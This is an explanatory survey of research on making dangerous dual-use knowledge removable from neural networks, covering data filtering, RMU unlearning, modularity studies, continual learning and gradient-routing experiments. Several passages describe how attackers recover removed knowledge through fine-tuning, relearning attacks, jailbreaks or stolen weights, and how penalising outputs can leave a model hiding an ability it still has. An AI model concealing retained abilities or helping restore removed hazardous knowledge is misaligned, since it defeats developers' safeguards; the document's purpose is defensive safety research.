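# Training Neural Networks So That Dangerous Knowledge Can Be Removed Later

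## Why is knowledge hard to remove from an ordinary neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and it stores what it learns from its training text in those numbers. Some of that knowledge is dual use, meaning that it has both harmless and harmful uses. For example, some of what helps a researcher make a vaccine also helps someone build a pathogen. Such knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model because it has no fixed place in the network. In work mostly from 2024 onwards, researchers therefore plan for removal before training starts, by steering chosen knowledge into a part of the system that the developer can later delete, detach or withhold.

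In this research, forget data is the training text whose influence should be removable, and retain data is the rest, whose influence should stay. Ablation means setting a chosen part of a network to zero or deleting it.

### How a network learns

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the training text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how far off the prediction was. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

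Training lowers the average loss in small steps. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone changed slightly. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the whole list in one sweep from the output layer back to the input, reusing each layer's results for the layer before it. An optimiser then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Pretraining is the long first run over a very large body of general text, and fine-tuning is any later, shorter run on narrower data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained research models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, well below the scale of the leading commercial models.

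Most current language models are transformers, which stack many blocks of the same design. Each block contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so the network can connect the word "it" to a virus mentioned in the previous sentence. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its hidden units, or neurons, takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, applies a nonlinear function and sends the result through another set of weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer of 254 million parameters, with 32 attention heads and 4,096 MLP neurons in each block.

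A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single MLP with many parallel ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to a few of them, so the model can hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Despite the name, nothing in ordinary training makes an expert correspond to a subject such as chemistry, since the router learns its choices from the loss.

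An adapter is a small set of weights that a developer adds to a base model and trains while the model's original weights stay frozen. LoRA, the usual kind, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix, so there are few numbers to train and store. A developer can then use one base model with many adapters, each stored in its own file.

### Why one fact spreads over many weights

If an output computed as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ is too low, gradient descent adjusts every weight with a non-zero input, because by the chain rule the gradient for each weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. The same thing happens across the millions or billions of weights in a transformer. When the network trains on a sentence about how a coronavirus enters a cell, the gradient of the loss has entries for attention heads and MLP neurons in every block, and the update changes nearly all of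 them slightly. The loss depends only on the prediction, not on where in the network an improvement comes from, so thousands of small changes across all layers can lower it as much as one large change in a single place.

Training on virology text updates the same weights as training on recipes or tax law. Much of what helps to predict virology text, such as English syntax, the names of proteins and the usual order of a methods section, also helps to predict other text. A network with limited parameters reaches a lower loss by reusing this knowledge. Zeroing the neurons that respond to virology would therefore also damage answers about vaccine storage, and it would still leave traces of virology knowledge elsewhere in the network.

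Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post on research by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, describes knowledge in ordinary training as "diffusing across the whole network". The post also says that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. A training method can change where the network stores knowledge, but it can't change the fact that making a vaccine and making a virus more transmissible draw on much of the same biology.

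### A test of hazardous knowledge

To test whether removal has worked, researchers need a measure of dangerous knowledge that is safe to publish. They most often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues built with specialists for over $200,000 (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). Its multiple-choice questions have four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of hazardous knowledge, and domain experts removed anything they judged sensitive. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions (another version of the paper gives 4,157). *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports roughly 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

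According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. Researchers usually report WMDP scores alongside scores on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, to show how much general knowledge the model has kept.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any virology. They made a stricter set of 868 questions by dropping those that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a set of 1,076 questions on which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The original questions are still widely used. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) still tests removal on WMDP with Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023.

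### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes forget data before training, so the network never receives a gradient from it. Researchers therefore treat a filtered model as the standard of comparison for all other removal methods. The pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues checks each document against a list of keywords, then runs a small classifier on documents that contain two or more of them. For pretraining, they used only the keyword list, which discarded 8.42% of the documents. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtered models withstood hostile fine-tuning for far longer than models with safeguards added after training.

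However, filtering depends on accurate labels. Shilov and colleagues give the *Deep Ignorance* filter a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%, so it catches 98 of every 100 hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. A more lenient filter would keep more useful biology but also let through more dangerous biology. Sorting whole documents is also crude, because an otherwise ordinary paper can contain a hazardous passage.

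Filtering also yields one model with one fixed set of abilities. A vetted biosecurity laboratory may need knowledge of virology that a public chatbot should lack, so a developer would have to train two models to serve both. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note that producing models with N different sets of abilities takes N training runs, which they consider prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

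### Unlearning after training

Post-hoc unlearning changes the weights of a model already trained on everything so that it loses some of the knowledge. This is much cheaper than a new pretraining run, and the developer can keep the original model. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned version to everyday users and the unrestricted one to approved users such as virologists.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) has become the usual example of an unlearning method. It fine-tunes a finished model on both forget data, which covers the knowledge to be removed, and retain data, which covers knowledge to be kept. On forget data, RMU pushes the activations at one chosen layer (the numbers that layer passes on) towards a large, fixed random vector, so that later layers can make little use of them. On retain data, it penalises any change from the original model's activations.

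In symbols, let h(t) be the updated model's activation vector for token t and h₀(t) the original model's. Let u be a random vector of length one, c its scaling factor, and α the weight on preservation. RMU then minimises

‖h(t) − c·u‖² averaged over forget data + α × ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² averaged over retain data.

On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut the score on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to chance, while MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. An earlier method, LLMU, left the biology score at 59.5% and nearly destroyed the model's ability to hold a conversation. RMU preserved college biology but, as a side effect, removed introductory virology, which is closer to the dangerous material. Li and colleagues attribute this to their use of general Wikipedia text as retain data, which does little to specify which virology to keep.

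A more serious doubt is whether unlearning removes the knowledge at all. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts. On the other supposedly removed facts, the models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Because the facts were chosen so that knowing some would not help in guessing the rest, the recovered answers must still have been in the weights.

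*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that further training easily reverses standard RMU because RMU acts largely along the principal directions of the activations, those in which they vary most. The paper proposes restricting unlearning to the minor directions, in which the activations vary less. This may make post-hoc unlearning harder to reverse, but the method still has to find and undo what pretraining has already spread through the network.

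### What a removable design has to achieve

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly, using questions whose answers nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the other answer had been true, the weights after removal should not be predictably different. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer should be zero. Nobody can check this directly for a whole field of knowledge in a large model, so experiments test for weaker conditions.

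A removable design should keep the loss on retain data close to that of an ordinary model. After ablation, its loss on forget data should be high, ideally as high as that of a model that never trained on that data. It should also resist relearning, which is the return of removed knowledge when an attacker, or a customer with an innocent purpose, trains the model further. Resistance to relearning should also be compared with that of a model that never saw the forget data, because any capable network can learn virology from enough text. Finally, the extra training compute, the loss of model quality and the added burden of serving must all be acceptable. Roland and colleagues set a demanding limit on compute, allowing all versions of a model together no more than a single ordinary training run uses. Meeting only one requirement proves little, since a developer can always raise the loss on forget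 data by ruining the whole model.

Resistance to relearning matters more against some attackers than others. Someone who can only query the model sends prompts through the developer's interface and receives text, sometimes with token probabilities. If the developer has ablated the model's virology knowledge, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's training to refuse) can recover little of it. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the same interface, which gives users a limited way to teach the model that knowledge again.

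An attacker who has the weights, whether the developer published them or someone stole them, can train the model for as long as they have money and data, and the developer cannot recall the copies. They can also switch back on any part that the developer only switched off. The developer therefore has to delete the removable part before an open release, and a company that keeps the full model for trusted customers still has to guard it against theft. Any attacker who can prompt the model can also paste dangerous text into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biothreat questions well when given a passage containing the answer, and deleting the removable part offers no obvious protection against this either.

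The main designs differ in where they put the influence of the forget data. Gradient routing masks the gradients from labelled forget data so that they update only a reserved part of the network, which the developer later sets to zero. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), by Roland and colleagues, adds a small extra MLP to every layer for each sensitive domain and directs that domain's updates there. Adapter designs keep the domain's knowledge out of the base model and store it in separate weights that the developer can detach. Expert designs train a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model so that a domain's knowledge concentrates in a few experts, which the developer can then remove. Datastore designs keep the knowledge outside the weights, in a collection of text or vectors that the model retrieves from when it answers. O'Brien and colleagues note that a provider could give only trusted users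 access to such a collection.

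## What did earlier research learn about dividing a network into parts?

A developer who wants to delete part of a network must know what that part does and how much the rest depends on it. Researchers worked on both problems before they were concerned with removing dangerous knowledge. Those who study modularity ask whether a network consists of separable parts, mostly because they could then study each part by itself. In continual learning, a network learns one task after another, and researchers often reserve weights for each task so that new tasks don't overwrite old ones. Most of these experiments used image classifiers or toy arithmetic, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

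### How strongly are the parts connected?

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a network as a weighted graph. Each neuron is a point, and each connection between neurons in adjacent layers is a line weighted by the absolute value of that connection's weight in the network. A clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into groups, favoring strong connections within groups and weak ones between them.

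They scored the result with the normalised cut, or n-cut. For groups X₁ to X_k,

n-cut = sum over all groups of W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the lines that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) adds up the weight of all lines at each of the group's neurons. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection weight that goes to other groups. A low n-cut therefore means the network is highly clusterable.

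When divided into 12 groups, untrained MLPs with four hidden layers had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, meaning that about 86% of a typical group's connection weight led to other groups. Training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, lowered the n-cut to 10.0. Pruning, which here set 90% of the weights to zero, lowered it to 8.9. Combining pruning with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered it to 8.4, but about 70% of a typical group's connection weight still led to other groups.

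A few large weights can make any graph look clustered, so Filan and colleagues also compared each network with 50 copies that had their weights shuffled within each layer. All five MLPs trained on MNIST without dropout or weight penalties were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies, both before and after pruning. Small convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, mostly were not. Large published image classifiers were more clusterable than at least 98% of their shuffled copies, but sometimes only slightly. Inception-V3's n-cut was 2.91 and its shuffled copies averaged 2.94, so most of its clusterability came from its architecture rather than from what it had learned.

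Filan and colleagues then tested what makes clusters form. In one experiment, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. A network can process the two halves separately before combining them. Relative to their shuffled copies, networks trained on this task were more clusterable than networks trained on images whose halves showed the same digit.

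Another experiment, closer to the problem of removal, used a mixture of MNIST digits and images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. The n-cut was 7.96 for the mixture, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. If each kind of image had its own region of the network, the mixture should have had the lowest n-cut. The line images were artificial, and Filan and colleagues doubt how far the result generalises, but it gives no sign that a network sorts different kinds of data into different places by itself.

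The choice of clustering method also affects which neurons are grouped together. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange and colleagues compared methods that group neurons by upstream information, about the inputs, with methods that use downstream information, about the outputs. Methods of the same kind usually produced similar groups, but the groups from one kind had little in common with those from the other. A developer who used clustering to decide what to delete could therefore get two quite different answers.

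### Which weights does a task need?

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the weights that a particular task needs, since connections alone don't show what a group of neurons does. They first trained a network on the full problem and froze its weights. They then gave each weight an adjustable probability of being kept, starting at 0.9, and trained only these probabilities on one part of the problem. At each step, they used the probabilities to draw random masks that turned weights on or off. A penalty on keeping weights lowered the probabilities of those the task didn't need. At the end, they kept every weight whose probability was above one half.

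Inverting the mask removes the weights it selected. If a task has its own weights, the inverted network should fail at that task but still do everything else. Csordás and colleagues tried this on networks that could add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. Guessing would be right 1% of the time. They used an ordinary feedforward network, which passes information once from input to output, and an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps and carries information between them.

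| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those selected for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Those selected for multiplication | 20% | 17% |
| LSTM | Those selected for addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Those selected for multiplication | 1% | 2% |

Only the first row looks at all like selective removal, and even there multiplication lost almost a third of its accuracy. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two tasks overlapped most in the input and output layers.

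The result changed when the network had to add two pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. Removing the weights for the first pair left the LSTM with 2% accuracy on that pair and 100% on the second. The feedforward network's accuracies were 20% and 94%. Both networks had learned addition twice, in mostly separate weights. Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs lie than on how similar two tasks are. A language model uses the same vocabulary for every subject, so the experiment with shared inputs and outputs is probably the better guide to how the weights for virology and cookery would overlap.

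A further test in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* suggests that deleting the weights selected for a task may not remove a network's ability to do it. Csordás and colleagues repeated the double-addition experiment but removed the selected weights only from the hidden layers. The networks still scored around 90% on the task whose weights had been removed. The mask had found weights that were sufficient for the task but not necessary, apparently because the hidden layers contained spare subnetworks that could do the same job.

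Image classifiers gave a more encouraging result. Csordás and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and dogs. They trained a mask on nine of the classes so that weights useful only for the tenth would drop out. In a simple convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, with only small losses on the others. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, it fell by almost 100%. Without its aeroplane weights, the simple network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Networks can thus develop weights that serve one class almost exclusively. However, the experiment measured accuracy straight after removal, not how quickly further training would bring the class back.

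More recent work on transformers also supports testing a part by removing it. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) examined when attention heads develop a recognisable attention pattern and when a model starts to depend on them. Two models depended on certain heads about 2 billion training tokens before those heads developed their usual pattern. At one stage of training, other heads had a sharp pattern, but removing them did not measurably damage the function they were supposed to serve.

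### Training a network to be modular

If ordinary training doesn't produce clean parts, a developer can try to encourage them. Filan and colleagues added a training penalty that makes a network's graph easier to divide. In a small MLP trained with pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut, a measure that is lower when a network is easier to divide, from 7.1 to 5.5, but test accuracy fell from 93% to 90%. Another method took less compute because it changed only the starting weights. They randomly assigned each hidden neuron to one of ten groups, then strengthened the weights within groups and weakened those between them. After ordinary training and pruning on MNIST, the n-cut was 5.8 instead of 8.9, with almost no change in accuracy. This method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

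Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, took their idea from the brain, where a long connection costs more energy and space than a short one. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position in space and adds a wiring cost to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × sum over all connections of (length × absolute weight).

The factor λ sets how much weight training gives to wiring length. Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections, so the method also swaps neurons within a layer whenever a swap shortens the wiring. When two outputs depended on entirely different inputs, the network split into two parallel modules, visible in a drawing of its connections. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. All these networks were small enough to train on a laptop-class processor within two hours.

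Visibly separate modules did not always have separate functions, though. A network trained on addition modulo 59 had three parallel modules and perfect accuracy, but removing any one of them cut accuracy to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a kind of voting, in which all three modules contribute to each answer. A developer could not have deleted one module to remove a particular part of the network's knowledge.

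Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a simpler measure. They divided the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into k groups and defined clusterability C as the sum of the squared weights inside groups, divided by the sum of all squared weights. Random weights give about 1/k. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the best division they found into two groups had a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. They then trained networks to minimise cross-entropy loss minus λC, which favours weights inside groups over weights between them. The groups were arbitrary, equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. A one-layer transformer trained this way learned modular addition perfectly with almost no weight between groups.

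Golechha and colleagues reported in February 2025 that the groups specialised. On CIFAR-10, one group could recognise ships almost on its own, and another could do the same for trucks. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, most predictions needed only one or two of the four groups, while a comparison model often needed three or four. In their July 2025 revision, however, they concluded that clustered models form smaller circuits, meaning that a given answer needs fewer connections, but do not show more task specialisation than ordinary models.

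The two findings are compatible because the clusterability loss depends only on the weights, not on subject matter. A network that spreads virology evenly over four isolated groups can score as well as one that keeps it all in a single group. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), which extends brain-inspired training to reinforcement learning, describes functional modularity as a combination of independence and specialisation. The clusterability loss rewards independence but not specialisation. Removal requires both, and the developer must also know which part holds the unwanted knowledge and be sure that no other part holds a copy.

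Labels can provide information for dividing a network that its weights alone cannot. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) bases its loss on a classifier's classes. One term encourages examples of the same class to activate the same neurons, and another discourages different classes from sharing them. Near-zero activations can still carry some influence between classes, so a third term favours compact modules. Gradient routing, including the version by Roland and colleagues, also relies on labels. Expert models may need less labelling, since *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) used only document boundaries to obtain groups of experts that specialise in domains.

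### Reserving weights for each task

Training a network on a new task can destroy what it learned before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. One family of remedies, called parameter isolation, gives each task weights that later tasks cannot change.

PackNet, which Mallya and Lazebnik introduced in *PackNet: Adding Multiple Tasks to a Single Network by Iterative Pruning* (2018), finds room for new tasks by pruning. It relies on the fact that a trained network usually has more weights than it needs. Mallya and Lazebnik illustrate the procedure with an image filter of 25 weights:

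1. The network trains on the first task, using all 25 weights.
2. Pruning sets the smallest 60% of the weights to zero, which frees 15 of them. The network retrains the remaining 10 on the first task to recover lost accuracy, and those 10 then stay frozen.
3. The second task trains the 15 free weights. The 10 frozen ones take part in the computation but don't change.
4. Pruning removes 33% of the second task's weights, which frees 5. After retraining, the other 10 are frozen too.
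5. The third task trains the last 5 weights and can use the 20 frozen ones.

In experiments on full networks, Mallya and Lazebnik pruned 50% or 75% of the available weights in each layer. They recorded which task each weight belonged to. To run an old task, they switched off every weight that belonged to a later one, so the network performed on the old task exactly as it had when training on that task ended.

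This guarantee is useful for removal because the third task's data never changed the first 20 weights, so deleting the last 5 leaves no trace of that data in the network. Deleting the first task's 10 weights could disrupt the second and third tasks, which both learned to work with those weights and have never run without them. PackNet can therefore remove tasks cleanly only in reverse order, starting with the most recent. A developer who knew in advance what might need to be removed could train on general text first and dangerous domains last, which is essentially what adapter designs do. Even then, a second dangerous domain would depend on the first unless the developer trained it without the first domain's weights.

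Later tasks may depend more on earlier ones when a network has less free space. Csordás and colleagues tested a similar procedure on a series of MNIST tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. After each task, they froze the weights it used and reset the rest. They also let every task relearn its first layer, which is enough to undo the scrambling, so later layers could in principle have been reused completely. While there was free space, tasks shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier ones. Sharing rose only when the network filled up, starting with the small output layer. Spare capacity might therefore make early tasks easier to delete, though the network would learn the same thing several times, and the experiment did not test deletion.

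Progressive networks add new weights for each task instead of pruning. In *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), Rusu and colleagues gave each task its own complete network, called a column, and froze the earlier columns. Side connections let the new column use what the earlier ones compute. This design prevents all forgetting of earlier tasks, but the model grows with every task, and the side connections can make later tasks depend on earlier ones, as in PackNet. Only the newest column can be deleted safely, because deleting an older one removes inputs that every later column may have learned to use.

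Hard attention to the task, by Serrà and colleagues (*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, 2018), lets training decide which neurons a task gets. For each task, the network learns a value between 0 and 1 for every neuron, and training pushes these values towards one end or the other. A penalty encourages later tasks to claim few new neurons. When a later task trains, the method multiplies the gradient of the weight between neurons i and j by

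1 − min(aᵢ, aⱼ),

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the highest values that any earlier task gave the two neurons. If earlier tasks fully use both neurons, the factor is 0 and the weight doesn't change. If one of them is free, the weight can learn normally. This is already a way of masking gradients, as gradient routing does. But hard attention protects old knowledge from new data, while a removable design has to keep forget data from influencing the weights that will stay.

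The training data also differ. In these experiments, tasks arrive one at a time with known labels, and the user normally specifies which task to run. Pretraining text covers thousands of subjects, often several in one document, and most of it has no domain labels. A user's question can also combine a harmless subject with a dangerous one, so there may be no single task whose weights the system should switch on.

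### Keeping forgettable tasks apart

Liu, Liu and Stone made deletion part of the continual learning problem in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022). In their setting, each task comes with an instruction to learn it permanently or temporarily. The user can later ask the system to forget a temporary task or to make it permanent. After a request to forget, the system should be statistically the same as if it had never learned the task. This standard is much like Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal.

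One earlier method keeps permanent tasks in a main network and trains each temporary task in a separate network. To forget a temporary task, the system deletes that task's network. The main network never trained on the task's data, so it doesn't need to change. If the user decides to keep the task, the system merges its knowledge into the main network and can no longer remove it by deleting a separate network.

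This avoids the dependence that makes early tasks in PackNet hard to delete, because no permanent task builds on one that may have to be deleted. However, it requires a separate network for every task whose future is undecided. The main network also gets no benefit from a temporary task until the user decides to keep it, even when the two have a lot in common.

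## How does gradient routing control where a network learns?

Gradient routing aims to make knowledge as easy to delete as if it were in a separate network, while keeping the shared learning of a single network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method, which changes only backpropagation. The whole network still takes part in every prediction, but each training example updates only the parts the developer has assigned to it.

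A developer who wants to remove a subject could instead penalise the model for correct predictions on it. Turner (2024), who supervised the gradient routing work, warned in a short talk, *Gradient Routing*, that such a penalty can teach the model not to display the ability while leaving it in place. Gradient routing lets the model learn the subject without penalty, but in a part of the network that the developer knows.

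### A network with two weights

A simple example is a network with two weights, a and b, that computes y = a·x + b·x. Both weights start at 0, the input x is 1, and the right answer is 1. The loss is ½(y − 1)², and the learning rate, which scales each update, is 0.5.

The network's first output is 0. By the chain rule, the gradient for each weight is (y − 1)·x = −1. Gradient descent subtracts 0.5 times the gradient, so a and b both rise to 0.5 and the output becomes 1, which is correct. If the developer now deletes b, the output falls only to 0.5, because half the answer is still in a.

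Suppose instead that the developer sets a's gradient to zero whenever the network trains on this example. After one step, b is 0.5, a is still 0 and the output is 0.5. Further steps take b to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on towards 1. Deleting b at any point leaves an output of 0, as if the network had never seen the example. Even here, routing slows learning, since the routed network gets only halfway to the correct output in the one step that the ordinary network needed to reach it.

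A mask can also multiply a gradient by a fraction or a negative number. If it multiplies a's gradient by −0.75, the first step takes a to −0.375 and b to 0.5, so a moves away from the right answer while b moves towards it. If training continues, the weights settle at a = −3 and b = 4, which add up to 1. Deleting b then leaves −3, a much worse answer than the untrained network gave. Cloud and colleagues used the same factor in one of their language experiments.

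### Masks on the backward pass

Backpropagation works on a graph of the whole computation. Each node v is an intermediate result, and an edge leads from v to every later node u that uses it. Ordinary backpropagation computes

∂L/∂v = sum over u of (∂L/∂u × ∂u/∂v),

where L is the loss. Gradient routing puts a factor α on each edge, and the factor can differ from one training example i to the next:

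routed ∂L/∂v = sum over u of (αᵢ(v,u) × routed ∂L/∂u × ∂u/∂v).

If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A factor of 0 blocks the gradient along an edge, a factor between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a negative factor reverses it. The rule applies at every node on the way back to the input, so blocking the gradient at one edge also affects the gradients of everything before it. The forward pass, which computes the prediction, doesn't change, and any standard optimiser can use the modified gradients.

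In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, the method takes only a few lines:

```
for layer, mask in zip(layers, masks):
    out = layer(x)
    x = mask * out + (1 - mask) * out.detach()
```

The function `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes the backward pass treat them as constants, which is called a stop-gradient. If a neuron's output is 6 and its mask is 0.25, the last line gives 1.5 + 4.5 = 6, so the next layer receives the usual value. In the backward pass, the gradient flows only through the 1.5 term, which scales it to a quarter of its normal size.

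Storing a separate factor for every edge and every example would take a lot of memory, so Cloud and colleagues used one mask for each class of data, such as forget data and retain data, and applied masks at only a few layers. The extra multiplications are negligible compared with a transformer's matrix multiplications.

The developer also has to decide how finely to sort the data. In their language experiments, Cloud and colleagues routed single tokens and ignored the surrounding words. This takes little effort, but it treats "cell" the same way in "prison cell" and "infected cell". Shilov and colleagues later labelled whole Wikipedia articles, which takes context into account but sends an article's ordinary English to the reserved neurons along with its biology. Developers can also fill a batch, the group of examples used for one update, with a single kind of data and apply one mask to all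 of it. *Selective Modularity*, a research agenda that followed the original work, suggests using a classifier's confidence to set how strongly each token is routed. This might catch ideas that no single word reveals, such as dishonesty, although text about such ideas also contains much that the model should keep.

Researchers choose where to send the data partly by trial and error. The reserved part must be large enough to learn what it receives, and the rest of the network must still work without it. Cloud and colleagues chose MLP neurons for removal because earlier research had found factual knowledge there. They also tried attention heads, but deleting those hurt performance on the retain data too much.

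### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

Cloud and colleagues first tested the method on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then redraws the image from it. Their autoencoder compressed each handwritten digit from the MNIST collection into 32 numbers. They let the digits 0 to 4 update only one half of the code and the digits 5 to 9 only the other half, while a single decoder redrew the image from all 32 numbers.

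To check the split, they trained additional decoders that could read only one half of the code and not change it. If such a decoder fails to redraw a digit, the information it needs is probably not in that half. The table gives the average error per pixel for a decoder that read only the half reserved for digits 5 to 9. The penalties listed in the table discourage large values in the code and correlations between the two halves.

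| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, with both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, without the correlation penalty | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| No routing, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Only on 5–9, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only on 5–9, with a penalty on large values | 0.27 | 0.11 |

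With routing and both penalties, the split was almost complete, and the decoder drew nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. Without the penalties, routing produced no useful split, because the half-code was unreadable for all ten digits.

The last two rows give reason to doubt that data filtering is the ideal. An autoencoder trained without the digits 0 to 4 still produced codes from which a decoder could redraw them well. It could learn the features it needed from the other digits, since the strokes in an 8, for example, also appear in a 3. A penalty on large values achieved most of the separation without routing, but only in a network that had to handle half the digits. Routing kept the groups apart in a single network that handled all ten.

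Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and assigned 50 classes to each half of the network's internal representation. The halves specialised strongly, but the classifier became significantly less accurate. Brief checks suggested that routing caused this loss and that the penalty only made the halves more specialised.

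### One word and one direction

The next experiment used a language model. In a transformer, the residual stream is a long list of numbers at each position that carries information from block to block. Every block reads these numbers and adds to their values. A single entry in the list normally has no meaning a person could recognise.

Cloud and colleagues tried to give one entry of the residual stream a meaning in advance. They trained a 303-million-parameter transformer on about 5.9 billion tokens of educational web text. Wherever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 through every entry except the first. In those layers, the model could therefore improve its prediction of that word only through the weights that write to the first entry.

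They then checked which tokens the model's output layer associated most closely with that entry. "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona, none of which they had routed. The 300 closest tokens included Yosemite, almonds and Schwarzenegger, but also Kenya and "villain", so the entry covered a broad range of concepts, some with no clear link to California.

They could also use the entry to steer the model. When they added −30 to it after layer 10, the model began to write about Californian wine, farming and clouds. This did not always work, and one of the five published samples discusses the nervous system without mentioning California. Although nothing was deleted in this experiment, routing a single word had led the model to represent related ideas in the same entry. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, and it matters most when a developer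 cannot label all the dangerous text.

### Expand, route, ablate

To remove knowledge, Cloud and colleagues used a three-step procedure called "expand, route, ablate". They tested it most thoroughly on a 28-million-parameter transformer that they trained on 400,000 very simple children's stories written by a language model. The forget data was every story that contained "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals, about 20% of the total.

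To expand the model, they added 64 neurons with random weights to the MLP in each of the first five of its eight layers. They trained the whole model from scratch. On retain stories, training updated every weight as usual, including those of the added neurons. On forget stories, the mask on the original neurons in those five layers depended on the token. "Tree" appears only in forget stories, so its mask was the full factor of −0.75. "Bird" occurs about 73 times per 10,000 tokens in forget stories and 19 times in the others, and the original neurons learned from it at about 27% of the normal rate. Common words such as "room" had no mask.

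Finally, they deleted the 320 added neurons and fine-tuned the model on 64 retain stories to repair some of the damage. They kept the version with the lowest loss on those stories, which usually appeared within two steps.

A comparison model went through the same expansion, deletion and fine-tuning, but without routing. Deleting its added neurons made almost no difference, so routing had moved knowledge of trees into the routed model's added neurons. When every forget story had a label, RMU raised the forget loss more than routing did. Routing did better than RMU and data filtering when many forget stories had no label. But it did worse than both on retain stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

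Samples from larger training runs, on 1.6 million stories, make the damage easier to see. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a model trained only on retain stories treated the tree as a character called Bob, who went to the shop for some thread. The story showed no knowledge of trees, but its sentences were complete. The routed and ablated model produced fragments, such as a tree that "got a yummy". In a story that began with a girl called Lily, it wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", where the missing word is almost certainly "tree". Unlike the first model, which had learned to tell stories without trees, it still wrote sentences that needed the word but left it out. A high forget loss can therefore reflect broken language as well as missing knowledge.

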